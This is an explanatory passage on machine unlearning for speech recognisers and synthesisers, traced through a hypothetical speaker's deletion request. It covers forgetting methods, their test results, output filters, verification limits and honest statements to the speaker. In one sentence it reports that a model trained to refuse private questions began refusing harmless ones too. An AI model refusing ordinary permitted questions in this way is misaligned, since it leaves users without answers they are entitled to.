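A small step along *g*⊥ hardly changes the loss on the retained clips in the batch. The method combines this step with some ordinary training on the retain set. It can work with a small retain set, which is useful when the original training data aren't available.

Averaged over five readers, the word error rate (WER) on the removed reader's new recordings rose from 10.06% to 98.53%. On other people's test recordings, it rose by about a quarter, from 11.08% to 13.98%. The competing methods did much worse, and one got every word wrong for every speaker.

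This result would harm someone who has asked a developer to delete her data. Ana could no longer dictate a message, though a model trained without her recordings would transcribe her as it would any other stranger. A contributor with Parkinson's disease might lose the only recogniser that works for him. The failure would also reveal the request, since anyone with a recording of Ana could notice that the recogniser fails only on her voice. To fail on her voice in particular, the model also has to keep some information that distinguishes her voice from others.

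Someone who doesn't want to be transcribed at all, for example on monitored calls, might reasonably want to be unintelligible to a speech model. A developer should therefore ask Ana whether she wants this or only wants her data deleted, and not assume it from a deletion request.

For other kinds of software, such as speaker recognisers, failing to identify Ana can be the right result, because a recogniser trained without her would have no label for her. Lizzo and Heck (*QR-Erase*, 2026) removed the directions in a model's parameters that were specific to the forgotten speakers. Accuracy in identifying those speakers fell from 87.1% to 16.4%, while accuracy for the others fell from 87.4% to 83.3%. Lizzo and Heck also found that information about a speaker was spread over more layers than information about individual recordings, which may make targeting a single layer riskier.

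A speech synthesiser retrained without Ana's recordings might still clone her voice if a user supplies a sample of it. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes how to train a synthesiser not to imitate certain people even when it is given such a sample. The voice it produces instead must not follow a fixed pattern, such as a constant change of pitch, that a user could reverse. Ana would probably want the game studio to train its synthesiser this way as well as delete her recordings.

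### Other tests on speech

Many experiments count a method as successful if the model's accuracy on the forget set falls to the level of guessing, even when the gold model would do much better. In *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) removed 100 recordings from a model that recognises seven emotions, using only those recordings. Their best method reduced accuracy on them to 14%, about the level of guessing, while the gold model, which had never been trained on them, got 96% right. The method also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar speakers from 90% to 70%.

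In *Alexa, can you forget me?*, Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods against the gold model. They tested the methods on software that identifies what a spoken command asks for, using recordings in English, Italian, German and French. Each speaker whose data they removed had contributed at least 100 recordings.

Gradient ascent was up to 1,748 times as fast as retraining. In that fastest case, however, it lowered the membership score only from 0.628 to 0.604, about a fifth of the way to the gold model's 0.506. The researchers' combined measure still ranked it first in that case, because it gives speed and forgetting equal weight. That may suit an engineer comparing methods, but the speed doesn't help Ana if most of the trace remains.

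Longer training made removal harder. After five rounds of training, a variant of gradient ascent lowered the membership score from 0.561 to 0.496, slightly below the gold model's 0.510. After 60 rounds, the same method hardly changed the score. Developers who expect deletion requests therefore have a reason to stop training early, even if a few more rounds would improve accuracy slightly.

The words a model has memorised may matter more to Ana than traces of her voice. In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, Liu (2026) trained a spoken question-answering model on both private facts and harmless ones about invented people. When asked in new synthetic voices for the private facts, such as phone numbers and salaries, the model revealed 49.4% of them.

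| Model | Private answers revealed | Harmless answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 65.3% |
| Moderate gradient ascent | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| Longer gradient ascent | 1.0% | 37.0% |
| Retrained without the private facts | 0.7% | 70.4% |

Gradient ascent removed most of the leakage with little damage to the model's answers to harmless questions, but removing the rest made those answers worse. Liu also trained the model to refuse questions about private information. This makes the model less likely to reveal an answer but isn't designed to remove the answer from its parameters, and the model began to refuse harmless questions as well.

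### Blocking the output

The weakest option leaves the model unchanged and filters its output. If the recogniser has memorised the name of Ana's doctor, the developer can block that name. But the filter will also block it when another patient dictates a letter to the same doctor, and the developer has to keep the name on a list.

Blocking a voice requires even more information about the speaker. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (Su, Yan and Le, 2026) presents a filter for meetings that compares each moment of sound with stored samples of people who have opted out. When a voice matches, the filter suppresses the information the recogniser uses to work out the words, but the transcript still shows that someone spoke. The filter works for people who were never in the training data.

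The filter reduced the share of opted-out speakers' words that appeared in the transcript from 72.3% to 48.2% in English meetings, and the share of their characters from 73.6% to 27.3% in Mandarin meetings. Even when only opted-out speakers were talking, 48.1% of the English words were transcribed. Such a filter might one day help Ana's brother in a video meeting, but it would do little for Ana's deletion request, because the developer would have to keep samples of her voice and her influence on the model would remain.

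### Why a passed test isn't proof

After a developer alters its recogniser, a membership test may not detect the deleted recordings. Lizzo and Heck (2026) argue in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* that this result shows only that the model behaves as if it had forgotten under the conditions of that test. Someone might still recover the information in another way.

In one experiment, researchers took a language model trained on facts about invented authors and removed some of the facts in English. The model then passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. The facts were artificial and the main analysis covers one unlearning method, so the size of the effect may differ for real personal data. Even so, one failure is enough to show that passing the test in one language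 or script does not guarantee passing it in another.

Lizzo and Heck recommend three increasingly demanding tests. To check for the name of Ana's doctor, a developer could first play the model her original sentence with the name masked. It could then have another person say the sentence or reword it. Finally, it could let an attacker search for the name with any available technique, including a little further training to see if it returns. Passing all three tests would be much better evidence of deletion than passing only the first, but they accept that no such testing "can certify deletion".

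Examining the parameters can't establish whether a model has unlearned Ana's recordings either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that different datasets can produce the same model, so a developer could present an unchanged recogniser and argue that training without Ana's recordings might have produced it. Even a record of the training steps can't formally prove that certain data were absent. The paper concludes that outsiders can audit only a developer's claim to have used a particular algorithm designed for auditing.

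The best answer to the objection is therefore evidence about the training process. Before retraining, the developer could give an auditor a fixed list of hashes of all the training clips, along with the code and the random seeds. The developer would save the parameters at regular intervals, and the auditor would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether the results matched the saved parameters. The auditor should also search the audio itself for Ana's clips, because converting a file to another format changes its hash. This evidence would be hard for the developer to fake, though it wouldn't be a mathematical proof.

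*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains that most checks of unlearning work best when developers plan them before a deletion request arrives. One example is a canary, an artificial training item that makes memorisation easy to detect. Ana could record an invented sentence about a "Doctor Quandle" when she joins. If the recogniser still supplies that name after her data is removed, the removal has failed. If it doesn't, the developer has evidence about that sentence but not about the other 216 clips.

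### Models that other people already have

None of these methods changes a copy that someone has already downloaded. If the developer published the recogniser's parameters, it can release a corrected version, mark the old one as withdrawn and write to the users it knows. Those users may ignore the message, and anyone who has both versions can attempt the comparison attack.

Models fine-tuned from the recogniser are even harder to correct. A hospital that adapted it to medical dictation would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected version, and may no longer have the recordings it used. The hospital's original fine-tuning probably didn't remove Ana's influence, judging by the results for further training in Ok and colleagues' experiment.

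A developer that expects speakers to withdraw consent can keep the recogniser on its own servers, where replacing one model updates the service for every customer. If it publishes the parameters, it can use the licence to require users to move to new versions, but it would struggle to enforce this against people it can't identify. The developer should explain this to speakers before the release, because afterwards it no longer controls every copy.

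### What the developer can tell Ana

| What the developer does | Extra cost | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains now | A full training run | "We trained the model we now use without your recordings." |
| Retrains her shard | About a twentieth of a run, if it sharded by speaker | "We retrained the part that learned from you, and the model no longer uses the old part." |
| Leaves her out of the next run | Almost none | "By 30 June we will replace the model with one trained without your recordings. Until then, the old one stays in use." |
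| Relies on differential privacy | Lower accuracy for everyone from the start | "The model learned from you, but we limited how much any one person could affect it." |
| Uses unlearning | Usually a small part of a run, plus testing | "We changed the model to reduce your influence. Our tests found no trace of you, but they can't rule one out." |
| Blocks certain outputs | Little | "We try to stop these words from appearing. The model itself hasn't changed." |
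| Deletes only the files | None | "We won't train on your recordings again, but the model that learned from them stays in use." |

If the developer has published the model, it must add to each statement that other people may keep using earlier versions.

For a recogniser trained on 670 hours, the best choice is probably to set a fixed date for the next training run, leave Ana's recordings out of it, and use a temporary filter if the model has memorised a name. The game studio should act faster if its synthesiser offers her voice. It can remove that voice from the product the same day and tell her that the parameters shared by all the voices will still reflect her recordings until it retrains the model.
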